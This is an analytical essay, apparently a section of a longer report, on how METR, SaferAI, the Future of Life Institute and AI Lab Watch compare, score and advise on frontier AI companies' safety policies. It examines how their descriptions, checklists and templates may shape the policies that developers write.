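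Thresholds can also measure different things. Several companies worry about AI that speeds up AI research, since dangerous capabilities might then arrive faster than anyone can oversee them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's High threshold is a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. Google DeepMind has a level for a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress already well above its historical rate. The company might therefore be able to confirm that level only after the acceleration had begun. A model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds and not the others.

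xAI will deploy a model if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons on an internal test. This threshold does not directly measure capability, because a model with expert knowledge of pathogens could pass by reliably refusing to answer. Anthropic's threshold is meant to detect that knowledge before refusals hide it. METR's comparison has an entry for both companies under capability thresholds.

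The count also didn't reflect a change in which dangers companies track. In March 2025, METR listed persuasion among the risks in OpenAI's policy, while Google DeepMind's policy had no such category. By December, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks, and Google DeepMind had added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. Both companies still had all nine elements. Google DeepMind's addition may be partly a response to the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to address the risk of harmful manipulation.

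When METR finds no commitment of a given kind in a company's policy, that suggests the company has made no such public promise. But METR warns that it may have overlooked something, or that the company may keep the relevant rules in another document. NVIDIA's two new entries suggest that the first warning should be taken seriously.

### Policies that depart from the common form

METR stresses that each policy takes its own approach to risk. It notes that Cohere and NVIDIA consider risks in particular areas of use as well as catastrophic ones, and that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

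Cohere's policy concerns its business customers and covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure computer code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. NVIDIA's policy includes cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but also unlawful discrimination at scale, and it rates a model's risk by the model's intended use and autonomy as well as its capabilities. Cohere's four out of nine therefore partly reflects the different kind of document it wrote. Whether that is reasonable depends on how close its models are to the frontier, which a table of elements does not measure.

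Magic's policy says that once its models answer more than half the questions correctly on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the company must put in place a full system of dangerous-capability tests before it develops them much further. For deployment, xAI's policy requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, in addition to the limit on restricted questions. MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally.

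Numerical criteria like xAI's make it much easier to check whether a company kept its commitments, and most other policies have few of them. But such criteria can be lenient. A model could lie in 49% of the MASK cases and still meet xAI's criterion. METR's count of elements doesn't reflect how precise or lenient a policy's criteria are. A policy could have all nine elements without any numbers, while xAI's has only six.

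xAI's revision is interesting because it points both ways. The company gained two of the common elements, which fits the idea that it was moving towards the others. Yet the draft that METR quoted in March spoke of benchmarks that xAI "could" use, and the finished policy turned two of them into conditions for deployment. In the respect that most distinguished xAI from its peers, it became more distinctive.

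### The lists from the industry and the UK institute

Other organisations have drawn up lists that overlap with METR's but have a different purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes what a policy should include, and presents this as a preliminary consensus among the Forum's member companies. The five components are identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, mitigating the risks, and governing the process.

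Most of METR's nine elements fit into these five. The Forum puts security, deployment safeguards and pausing under mitigation, and oversight and updates under governance. It also asks for things METR doesn't list separately, such as the reasons for choosing a threshold and an account of how outsiders helped to develop the policy. It doesn't mention capability elicitation. Much of its advice is qualified by "as appropriate" or "to the extent feasible", so a company's policy could follow it and still contain a good deal of discretionary language.

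When the Forum wrote its brief, only a handful of companies had published policies, and the Forum could say that all of them committed to restricting development and deployment if safeguards fell short. That was no longer true of the twelve policies in METR's December 2025 comparison, which included newer policies that did not copy everything in the earlier ones.

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) set out the UK institute's list in February 2025. The list has three core areas: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. For each area, the paper identifies emerging practices, drawing on what companies, governments and researchers then thought an effective policy should contain. Like the Forum, Buhl and colleagues offered guidance, although they called the paper a summary and a starting point for discussion.

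The three lists cover similar material and differ in length mainly because they group it differently. Their overlap is weaker evidence of a shared standard than it appears, because they share sources. The Forum drew on its members' policies, including the three that METR began with, and on the Seoul commitments, which METR also used to frame its comparison. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, written in 2023, had already listed nine processes for companies' safety policies, including setting thresholds in advance and being ready to pause.

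Forum members' policies tend to include more of METR's elements. METR did not draw its list from the policies of three members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, yet in December 2025 those policies together had 26 of a possible 27 entries. The six companies outside the Forum had 36 of 54, or 67%. This may be a case of what DiMaggio and Powell call normative isomorphism, with the Forum as the professional channel. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are also very large companies with plenty of policy staff, and G42's policy has all nine elements even though G42 is not a member.

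### How a description could become a norm

METR calls its comparison "descriptive, not prescriptive." It adds that a gap between a policy and the law does not necessarily mean that the company is breaking the law. METR also disclaims endorsement in its index. Developers can still use such descriptions as a guide.

Most simply, developers can use METR's comparison as a checklist. An employee with a few weeks to write the first policy for a company that signed the Seoul commitments could take from it nine headings, a short reason for each, and examples of what competitors have written. The December edition adds the relevant law, which makes it useful to the company's lawyers too. The nine headings can end up in the new policy without METR recommending them. METR itself used *Common Elements* this way, as a secondary source for an example framework that companies can adapt (METR, 2025).

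A comparison can also show what a policy leaves out. Few people would notice that a long policy did not say when the company tests its models, but METR's table lists the companies whose policies do, so a reader can quickly work out which are missing. A journalist could then ask Cohere why it is not on the list. Calling an element "common" also adds some pressure, because a company without it looks like an exception and may feel it has to explain itself.

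METR also decides what counts as a safety policy. In its index, it puts IBM and Samsung outside the group of twelve. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, while Samsung's framework concerned AI that runs on its devices. Both companies had published something in response to Seoul, so a different reviewer might have included them. Including them would probably have lowered the 82%, since documents on other subjects are likely to lack elements such as capability thresholds.

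METR's description could plausibly influence developers, but the policy texts alone can't show that it did. Magic's policy had seven of the nine elements, more than those of xAI, Naver, NVIDIA or Cohere. Magic published it before METR's first edition, so it could not have taken the elements from METR's list, although METR had been promoting the general idea of such policies since 2023.

The Seoul commitments are an obvious alternative source, since the passages METR reproduces from them cover six of the nine elements, all but capability elicitation, accountability and updating. Developers could also copy from one another's published policies or discuss them in person. UK AISI announced an invitation-only conference on designing safety policies, with about 100 people from the signatory companies and research organisations. It was planned for November 2024, about three months before the Paris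 deadline, when advice on drafting would have been most useful.

The law is a less likely source for the twelve original policies, since they all existed before the EU finished its Code and California passed SB 53. California's legislators may instead have written into law what most developers had already accepted. METR matched passages of SB 53 to seven of the nine elements, and the other two, halting development and capability elicitation, appear in the fewest companies' policies. However, the legislators could equally have started from the Seoul commitments.

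Capability elicitation offers the best chance of detecting METR's own influence. Neither the Seoul passages that METR quotes nor the Forum's list calls for it, so its spread would be hard to attribute to either. The same seven companies had it in both the March and December 2025 editions. This is only weak evidence against a strong effect, because most of the companies without it had not revised their policies. It may already be too late for a clear test, because the Code of Practice now requires its signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation. If more policies include it in future, the companies may simply be preparing for the regulator.

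## How SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute turn policies into scores

METR's count gives a company the same credit for a firm promise as for a loose one. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute try to tell the two apart, and both turn their judgments into scores that readers can use to rank the companies. SaferAI's researchers check each policy against a long list of criteria, while the institute asks a panel of experts to give each company letter grades based on a file of evidence.

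### SaferAI's checklist

SaferAI's criteria come mostly from outside the AI industry. Stelling and colleagues took them from Siméon Campos and colleagues' 2025 framework for managing AI risk, which adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Campos and two of his coauthors on the framework also worked on the ratings.

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers its models might pose, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it turns that limit into thresholds. Risk treatment covers the company's safeguards and how it checks that they keep working. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can object to them and who audits the results.

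On each criterion, a policy can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. A score of 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means exemplary work. The steps are smaller at the bottom of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing silence from a token mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. Discretionary language lowers the score, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

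Companies can meet some criteria in two ways. For security, a company can earn marks either by describing its measures precisely and showing that they are sufficient, or by having outsiders verify them, and the higher score counts. The second option could suit a company that would rather not publish details of its defences, but no company's plans for outside verification scored high enough to change its score.

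One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores and compared them across companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. This should prevent companies such as Meta and G42 from getting different scores for the same wording. But it tests reliability less well than having two people score the same policy separately, because the reviewers were checking scores that someone else had proposed. Separate scoring would show how much the result depends on the scorer.

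SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining the 780 scores. Most scores come with quotations, reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company's policy staff can usually find out exactly what SaferAI thought was missing. Stelling and colleagues say that every score has all three, but a few don't. For example, Anthropic's zero for lacking a central risk team has no suggestion.

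SaferAI sometimes gives very different companies identical advice. Anthropic's policy deals with catastrophes and Cohere's with the risks of business software, but neither describes a process for discovering unknown kinds of risk before release. SaferAI tells both companies, in the same words, to commit to such a process and describe its methods, resources and expertise. If both followed this advice closely, they would write much the same paragraph.

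### Why SaferAI reads only the policy

SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and the system cards published for individual models. The later ratings use only the safety policy. Stelling and colleagues argue that a policy is a lasting commitment, whereas a model's documentation may describe something the company did only once. Large companies also publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage, and the level of detail varies even between models from the same company.

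The narrower scope means that some work earns no credit. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for any kind of harm rather than a particular one. Its policy doesn't mention the practice, so SaferAI gave it 0% for identifying unknown risks. SaferAI reasons that readers can't tell from an old paper whether the company still does this kind of testing.

That rule is reasonable, but it gives developers a reason to move material from research papers and system cards into their policies. If they all do so, the policies will cover more of the same topics, whether or not the companies change how they test their models.

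Raters sometimes have to judge which document to treat as a company's policy. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but SaferAI scored the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

### Scoring Anthropic's promise to pause

One criterion is whether a company will stop if it can't put the required safeguards in place. To meet it in full, the policy must commit the company to pausing development or deployment, and explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model that people were already using.

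SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. That version sorts safeguards into levels, and the strictest level it defines in any detail is ASL-3. Anthropic promised that if a model needed ASL-3 security and the company didn't yet have it, the company would not train any model of equal or greater capability until it did.

The policy was more flexible about safeguards that were late. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying it out, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

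SaferAI gave Anthropic's commitment to pausing a score of 50%. The commitment was clear, but Anthropic hadn't said in advance what the interim measures would be, which left a lot to the discretion of two executives. For a higher score, SaferAI wanted an explicit level of risk at which development would stop, and conditions and procedures for withdrawing a model.

Another scorer might reasonably have given 75%, since the policy does say what would happen to a deployed model if everything else failed. xAI's score, also 50%, is harder to explain. Its policy says the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which Stelling and colleagues themselves call heavily hedged. G42 got only 25%, although its policy says development "must be paused" when security falls short.

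METR's December 2025 comparison suggests the opposite. It credits G42 with committing to halt both development and deployment, and xAI with committing to halt only deployment. Both organisations were reading published policies, so they must have interpreted the wording differently.

### From 65 scores to one percentage

SaferAI gives more weight to criteria it considers more important. The pause criterion makes up 20% of a group of criteria, which makes up 65% of the risk analysis dimension, which makes up 25% of the total. The criterion therefore accounts for 3.25% of the overall score (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25). Anthropic scored 50% on it, which added about 1.6 points to its overall score. Scoring 75% would have raised the overall score by another 0.8 points, and deleting the promise would have lowered it by 1.6.

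SaferAI weights the four dimensions equally, so Anthropic's overall score is the average of its four dimension scores: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, which SaferAI reports as 34%.

| Dimension | Number of criteria | Anthropic | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21 | 41% | 21% | 54% |
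| Risk governance | 20 | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 65 | 34% | 18% | 54% |

The dimensions carry equal weight but contain different numbers of criteria. The nine criteria on identifying risks make up 25% of the total, as do the twenty on governance, so a criterion on identifying risks counts for more than twice as much, on average, as one on governance. Some of the weights within dimensions are also open to dispute. A board committee that oversees risk and an oversight body outside the board are each worth 2.5% of the total, and together they count for more than the promise to pause.

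The published figures contain some small errors. On the criteria for risk thresholds, Naver's scores of 10%, 0% and 0% should average less than 5% under the stated weights, but SaferAI's table lists 15%. The error adds only about half a point to Naver's total, but it is a reason not to read much into the one point that separates Anthropic from OpenAI.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI on 33%. G42, whose policy SaferAI helped to write, came third with 24%. The median was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any dimension.

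These scores would be very low as exam marks, but Stelling and colleagues use a benchmark they call aspirational, meaning that it goes beyond what AI companies do now or could easily do. They chose it because regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to provide the same assurance as other dangerous industries, which have had decades to develop their methods.

SaferAI gave scores of 18% to 34% to the six companies whose policies had all nine of METR's elements in December 2025. They were also SaferAI's top six, although Amazon and Microsoft tied for the last of those places. The two methods therefore produce largely similar lists of the most complete policies. But a policy can have every element on METR's list and still score well under half on SaferAI's scale, as even Anthropic's did.

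### How the peer ceiling invites copying

Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the usual weights. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median, and every provision that counts towards it is already in some company's policy. It is therefore a good answer to a company that might dismiss a low score against an aspirational benchmark by saying that nobody could meet it.

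A policy that combined the best-scoring parts of existing policies would score 54%, but no company has written one. It would include Amazon's precise descriptions of security measures, G42's risk committee, NVIDIA's safety drills and Anthropic's testing schedule. It would also use the method for deciding which risks to prioritise from Cohere, which came last overall. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

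The easiest way for a company to raise its score is to find the best passage on each criterion and write something similar. SaferAI helps by naming the leaders and quoting many of the passages. Google DeepMind, for example, scored only 12% on governance. Matching its peers' best governance provisions would raise that to 75%, and that change alone would raise its overall score from 20% to 36%, higher than Anthropic's.

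Such promises could change what Google DeepMind does, since it would have to set up a risk committee, appoint a risk officer and bring in auditors, or break them. But it could overtake every other company in the ratings without improving its thresholds or safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues caution against reading too much into the ceiling, because a practice that works for one company may not work for another. They also suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish, because they face less pressure to carry them out. A leading developer could therefore copy a promise from a company that never expected to have to keep it.

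The ceiling is probably also a little too high, because picking the highest of twelve scores favours those that are too high by mistake. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 25% on some criterion, but a scorer has a one in ten chance of mistakenly giving each of them 50%. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%, so the ceiling for that criterion would usually be 50%. SaferAI's second round of review should catch some of these errors, but probably not all.

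SaferAI's method also rewards companies for doing something new. No company scored anything for stating its acceptable risk as a number that combines probability and severity, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The first company to do either would gain points it couldn't get by copying others, and would raise the score that others could reach by copying. A fully numerical limit on risk is worth about 2.3 points, more than Anthropic got for its promise to pause.

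So the ratings could push developers to copy other companies' practices or to invent new ones. For a company near the median, copying is a much easier way to improve. A company close to the highest score it could reach by copying would have to invent something, but in these ratings even Anthropic was almost 20 points below that score.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff compile the evidence for each indicator and pass it to seven experts in machine learning and AI governance.

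The Future of Life Institute has experts grade companies only on the domains that match their expertise. Each expert gives a company one grade per domain and decides how much each indicator within it matters. The grading sheets describe absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A. The institute averages the experts' grades to get the domain scores, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

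Some of the evidence comes from a 35-question survey that the institute sent to the companies on 20 April. It asks about things companies seldom publish, such as their whistleblowing policies and their financial ties to outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Replying is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can get some credit just for cooperating.

The table sets the institute's grades beside SaferAI's scores for the companies' 2025 policies. The institute calls its domain for safety policies "Safety Frameworks".

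| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety Frameworks grade | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | Not rated |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Not rated |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Not rated |

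The letter grades make some small differences look larger. A C+ corresponds to 2.3 points, and the institute appears to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for Safety Frameworks, though neither had published one. The Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI has a published policy and did only slightly better. The panel evidently gave little credit for simply publishing a policy, which differs from METR's approach and somewhat from SaferAI's.

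A company can't easily work out how to raise its grade from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's experts have no fixed weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a C means that every expert gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D. SaferAI publishes its weights, so a company can calculate how much a new paragraph might add to its score. The institute's approach makes its index harder to game but gives companies less to learn from.

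### The institute's advice and where it comes from

The Future of Life Institute tells each company what to improve. Its website introduces these recommendations as ways for companies to "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort", but some would take far more effort. For example, the institute tells xAI to build a substantial safety team and Anthropic to restore its earlier pause commitments.

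Other recommendations concern the policy's text and vary little between companies. The institute tells OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. In identical wording, it tells Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a full framework, do more than defer to regulators, and set up a whistleblower policy.

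Much of the Future of Life Institute's advice about policies resembles SaferAI's criteria because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain. The institute's four indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, and their descriptions follow the same outline. Under risk treatment, for example, both organizations look for security measures, deployment safeguards and positive evidence that a model is safe, all with continuous monitoring. The next table matches some of the institute's recommendations with the criteria they resemble.

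| The institute's recommendation | Similar SaferAI criterion | Company's SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: establish an executive risk officer | An executive risk officer with sufficient resources | 0% |
| Google DeepMind: establish an independent audit | Internal audit; external auditors | 10%; 10% |
| Meta: establish auditing of its policy | Internal audit; external auditors | 0%; 10% |
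| Meta: make thresholds measurable | Quantitative risk thresholds | 0% |
| Anthropic: use quantitative thresholds | Quantitative risk thresholds | 25% |

The two sets of advice are closer to one opinion received twice than to two independent opinions, though a company might take them as confirmation that it needs an executive risk officer.

One of the index's ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The institute also lists the Code's commitments beside the relevant indicators in the sheets that the experts read, and in 2026 it added provisions from the California, New York and Illinois laws. It explains Chinese regulation in the sheets too, so that the experts don't judge Chinese companies entirely by Western expectations.

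The institute stresses that the legal material is context and doesn't determine the grades. Experts can mark a company down even if it meets every legal requirement. But an expert who has just read what the Code requires will probably notice when a policy lacks it. SaferAI notes that its own criteria resemble parts of the Code. A developer that rewrites its policy for the EU's regulator may therefore get better ratings from both organizations without aiming to.

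### Why the raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI's scores and the institute's Safety Frameworks grades put the five companies that both organisations rated in nearly the same order. The order is the same for nine of the ten possible pairs of companies. The exception is Meta and Google DeepMind, which AI Lab Watch placed much further apart.

| Rating | What the rater looked at | Google DeepMind | Meta |
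|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Safety policies | 20% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, Safety Frameworks | Safety policies | C | C- |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | Public documents, news reports, benchmarks and a survey | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| AI Lab Watch | Public information about companies' actions | 20% | 5% |

SaferAI gave Meta and Google DeepMind nearly the same score because large differences between their policies cancel out. Using SaferAI's published weights, we calculate that Meta gained about 2.7 points on Google DeepMind for modelling how its risks could lead to harm, 1.7 for defining how much risk is acceptable and 1.3 for its promise to pause. Google DeepMind gained 2.5 points on Meta for covering the known kinds of risk and 1.3 for describing its security measures and deployment safeguards.

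The order of the two companies therefore depends on small differences in scoring and weighting. If Google DeepMind had matched Meta's score on the pause criterion, with its other scores unchanged, it would have finished about half a point ahead. It would also have finished ahead if SaferAI had given risk treatment about a third of the total weight instead of a quarter. SaferAI's ratings are best read as finding the two policies about equally good, rather than finding Meta's better.

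Stelling and colleagues suggest that Google DeepMind's discretionary language helps explain the result. They quote its statement that safety cases (the company's arguments that a model is safe enough) "may be updated if deemed necessary". But Google DeepMind and Meta both scored 50% on the criterion for which this statement is quoted. Meta's threat scenarios and its clearer promise to pause are better explanations.

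AI Lab Watch assessed companies more broadly. Zach Stein-Perlman listed actions companies could take to make AI safer, collected public information on whether they were taking them, and weighted the actions by their current importance. One category covers planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety proves difficult. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% in this category, the highest score of the seven companies, and gave Meta 0%.

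A company can't raise its score much in such a category by improving the wording of its safety policy. Stelling and colleagues say the disagreement arose because they looked only for explicit commitments, while other raters also considered safety research and the documentation of particular models.

The institute's grades support this explanation. Its experts put Google DeepMind only one step above Meta on safety policies. The gap was four steps for information sharing and for current harms, a category that includes how models perform on safety benchmarks. The experts therefore also found the companies close together when they judged roughly what SaferAI judged. Timing may explain part of this, because Meta had published a fuller policy by the time the institute collected its evidence.

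AI Lab Watch's numbers also deserve less confidence than the other two ratings. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the 2025 version, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the site as mainly a collection of information. When a reader asked why, in that case, it contained so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 37% would even mean.

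The same question applies to SaferAI, which can at least answer it by pointing to criteria, weights and quotations. Neither organisation's percentage measures how likely a company is to prevent a disaster, and 20% from one isn't equivalent to 20% from the other. Comparing Google DeepMind's lead over Meta within each rating makes more sense than comparing the two organisations' percentages directly.

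### What disagreement does to the pressure

As with sustainability ratings, companies can advertise whichever score makes them look best. Meta can say that its policy scored as well as Google DeepMind's, while Google DeepMind can cite its lead in the broader ratings. Journalists and job applicants who see both claims may decide that the ratings don't mean much.

However, raters can disagree about rank without giving conflicting advice. Nothing Meta could do to improve its rating from SaferAI would obviously lower its rating from Stein-Perlman or the institute. It could both write better thresholds and publish more safety research. When raters differ mainly because they look at different things, a developer that wants to satisfy all of them has more work to do, and may neglect some of it if time is short.

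The broader ratings also let companies earn credit for different strengths. The institute praised Google DeepMind for watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can detect it, and OpenAI for reporting on how it disrupts malicious uses of its models. SaferAI's rating does not consider a company's record in either area. A developer that cares about its standing in the institute's index therefore has reason to invest in work that would never appear in a standard safety policy.

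Developers have less freedom over the policy itself, because the raters largely give the same advice. SaferAI and the institute both want measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who can stop a release. This overlap is expected, since the institute borrowed heavily from SaferAI. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in its domain on existential safety, after adding newer work and more companies, so the three ratings are less independent than their different results suggest.

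Differences in how reviewers interpret policies may do more to preserve variety. METR and SaferAI judged the pause commitments of G42 and xAI in opposite ways, so a developer can't be sure which wording reviewers will prefer. It might write what it intends to do, or it might choose the vaguer wording, since SaferAI gave xAI's heavily hedged sentence twice the score of G42's explicit one.

Companies outside the leading group have fewer ratings to choose from. Of the twelve companies that SaferAI rated, six (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA) appear in neither the institute's 2026 index nor AI Lab Watch's 2025 scorecard. One of the six, Cohere, focused on harms that it can observe in business software today and explained why it left out more speculative ones. SaferAI judged the explanation inadequate and ranked Cohere last.

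## Templates, advice and citations that link reviewers to developers

Resemblance between policies is weak evidence of who influenced whom. Acknowledgements, citations and raters' disclosures of their own roles are stronger evidence, and such records exist for METR and SaferAI. Most of these records concern advice the reviewers gave while a company was writing its policy, rather than comparisons or grades they published afterwards.

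### The adviser behind the first policy

METR, then called ARC Evals, advised on the first safety policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023, before anyone had compared such documents. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". It had also consulted ARC Evals on tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that ARC Evals' framework for such policies "inspired our approach".

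A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out that framework for everyone else. METR, which had been consulting with several parties, listed five components of a good policy and gave sample language for each. It also hoped that third parties would compare and criticise developers' policies, and expected this to improve them. Eleven months later, METR published such a comparison itself.

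The nine common elements in METR's comparison fit under the five components METR had recommended in 2023, although capability elicitation fits less well than the rest.

| METR's recommendation, September 2023 | Common elements it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| Limits: the dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Capability thresholds |
| Protections: the safeguards needed to contain the risk | Model weight security; deployment mitigations |
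| Evaluation: procedures for catching early warning signs | Capability elicitation; evaluation timing |
| Response: readiness to pause and to handle dangerous models cautiously | Halting deployment; halting development |
| Accountability: ways to check that the company keeps its word and revises the policy openly | Accountability; updating |

METR calls its comparison descriptive, and it did find the elements in published policies. But it had helped with at least one of the three policies it drew the list from, so it was partly finding its own recommendations. This is good evidence that a reviewer influenced the standard structure, though as an adviser, before it had compared any policies. The evidence would be stronger if the five components were less general, since anyone writing rules for a dangerous machine would probably ask when it becomes dangerous and who can switch it off.

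A reviewer's advice can spread exceptions as well as commitments. METR's early advice suggested that a developer could reserve the right to keep scaling if it judged the risk from other companies' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent it, such as lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. This was an early proposal for a competitor-contingent clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards or accept more risk because of what rivals do.

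### METR's fill-in policies

METR has since written two example policies that companies can adapt. One, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers whose models are still behind the leading ones. The company fills in the scores on cheap public benchmarks above which stricter rules apply. For ProtocolQA, which tests knowledge of laboratory protocols, METR leaves the limit blank but gives reference scores of 79% for a human expert and 57.4% for GPT-4o.

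As long as its models stay below every limit and it has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data, the company mainly has to keep testing. Once a model crosses a limit, an outside organisation must approve the company's safety argument before the company trains a more powerful model. If the company cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the full tests that its security is adequate, it halts frontier development. An outside organisation also audits its compliance every year.

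METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a longer document aimed at the new regulations. METR drew mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and used its own common elements as a secondary source, then added California's SB 53 as another secondary source in November 2025. A key in that version distinguishes text derived from the Code or SB 53 from text that METR supplied. An earlier version, based on the third draft of the Code, came in English, French and simplified Chinese.

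METR released the framework into the public domain, so a company may copy whole pages without permission or credit. A policy could therefore contain text from the framework without mentioning METR.

METR's disclaimers have become stronger. At first it wrote that the example did not represent its view of an ideal policy and that nobody had reviewed it for legal compliance. By November 2025 it also said it did not believe the example was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. In its index of published policies, METR calls both examples "illustrative only" and offers to support frontier developers that are exploring such policies.

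A company with few policy staff may use the example anyway, because it saves months of work. METR has left some of the thinking to the company. After listing when to test a model, for instance, METR tells the company in brackets to add its own justification. A company that fills in the blanks without doing that thinking would have a policy with all the usual headings, but one that METR considers inadequate.

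### One template and the policies that followed it

Google DeepMind is a useful test of whether developers borrow from these examples, because it revised its policy soon after METR published two of them. In the example dated 13 August 2025, METR divided risk assessment into risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance determination. Forty days later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) used nearly the same three steps. Version 2.0, from February 2025, had organised the equivalent part around capability levels, tests and mitigations. METR's example and version 3.0 also both refer to "post-market monitoring" and to information that does not depend on a particular model.

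The timing suggests borrowing, but the Code of Practice, which came out in July with Google's support, is a likelier source for both documents.

METR's own influence should be easier to detect in details that a company could have chosen differently. The November 2025 example lists points during development when the developer will run quick tests. These include every doubling of effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power), the end of each phase of post-training, and the point before a model gets new tools or more teams get access to it.

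Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for checks on whether a model's capabilities have changed materially after a post-training run, and says the company "may also conduct" lightweight versions of its main tests. The end of post-training is the clearest match with METR's list, but version 3.0 had already mentioned it two months before METR's November example. The section on assessing risk does not list a doubling of compute, new tools or wider access as triggers for testing.

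Google DeepMind has moved away from the kind of precision in METR's example. Its first policy aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2.0 replaced both figures with an intention to test "regularly". The comparison therefore gives little evidence that Google DeepMind used METR's text, and some evidence that it preferred looser terms.

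### SaferAI's part in G42's policy

G42 says on its website that it built its policy "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". In its press release of 6 February 2025, G42 (2025) credits the two organisations with insights that helped shape the policy's approach to governance and risk mitigation.

SaferAI later rated the G42 policy it had helped write, placing the company third of twelve with a score of 24%. In two single-sentence footnotes, Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's involvement but do not explain which passages it worked on, or whether the people who advised G42 also scored it.

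G42 scored 38% on governance, one of the areas where it credits its advisers, against a median of 20%. Only Anthropic scored higher than G42. In the other three dimensions, G42 scored one to three points above the median. With a median governance score, it would have had about 20% overall, level with Google DeepMind and just behind Meta.

We would expect this pattern if SaferAI's advice had improved the policy by SaferAI's own standards, but also if raters were generous to passages their colleagues had helped write. G42 may also have found good examples easiest to follow in governance, where the best score among its peers is higher than in the other three dimensions.

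Advising a company and then rating it creates two problems. Raters may be reluctant to mark down their own organisation's work or to embarrass a company that asked for help. Even with fair raters, a company would have an advantage if its advisers knew what the raters valued. G42's high rank could then reflect its access to SaferAI as much as its approach to risk.

SaferAI's best answer to the first problem is that it published the reasoning behind its scores, so readers can compare G42's marks with those other companies got for similar wording. At least one comparison counts against favouritism, since G42's promise to pause got half the score of xAI's vaguer one. G42's overall score was also low, at 24%.

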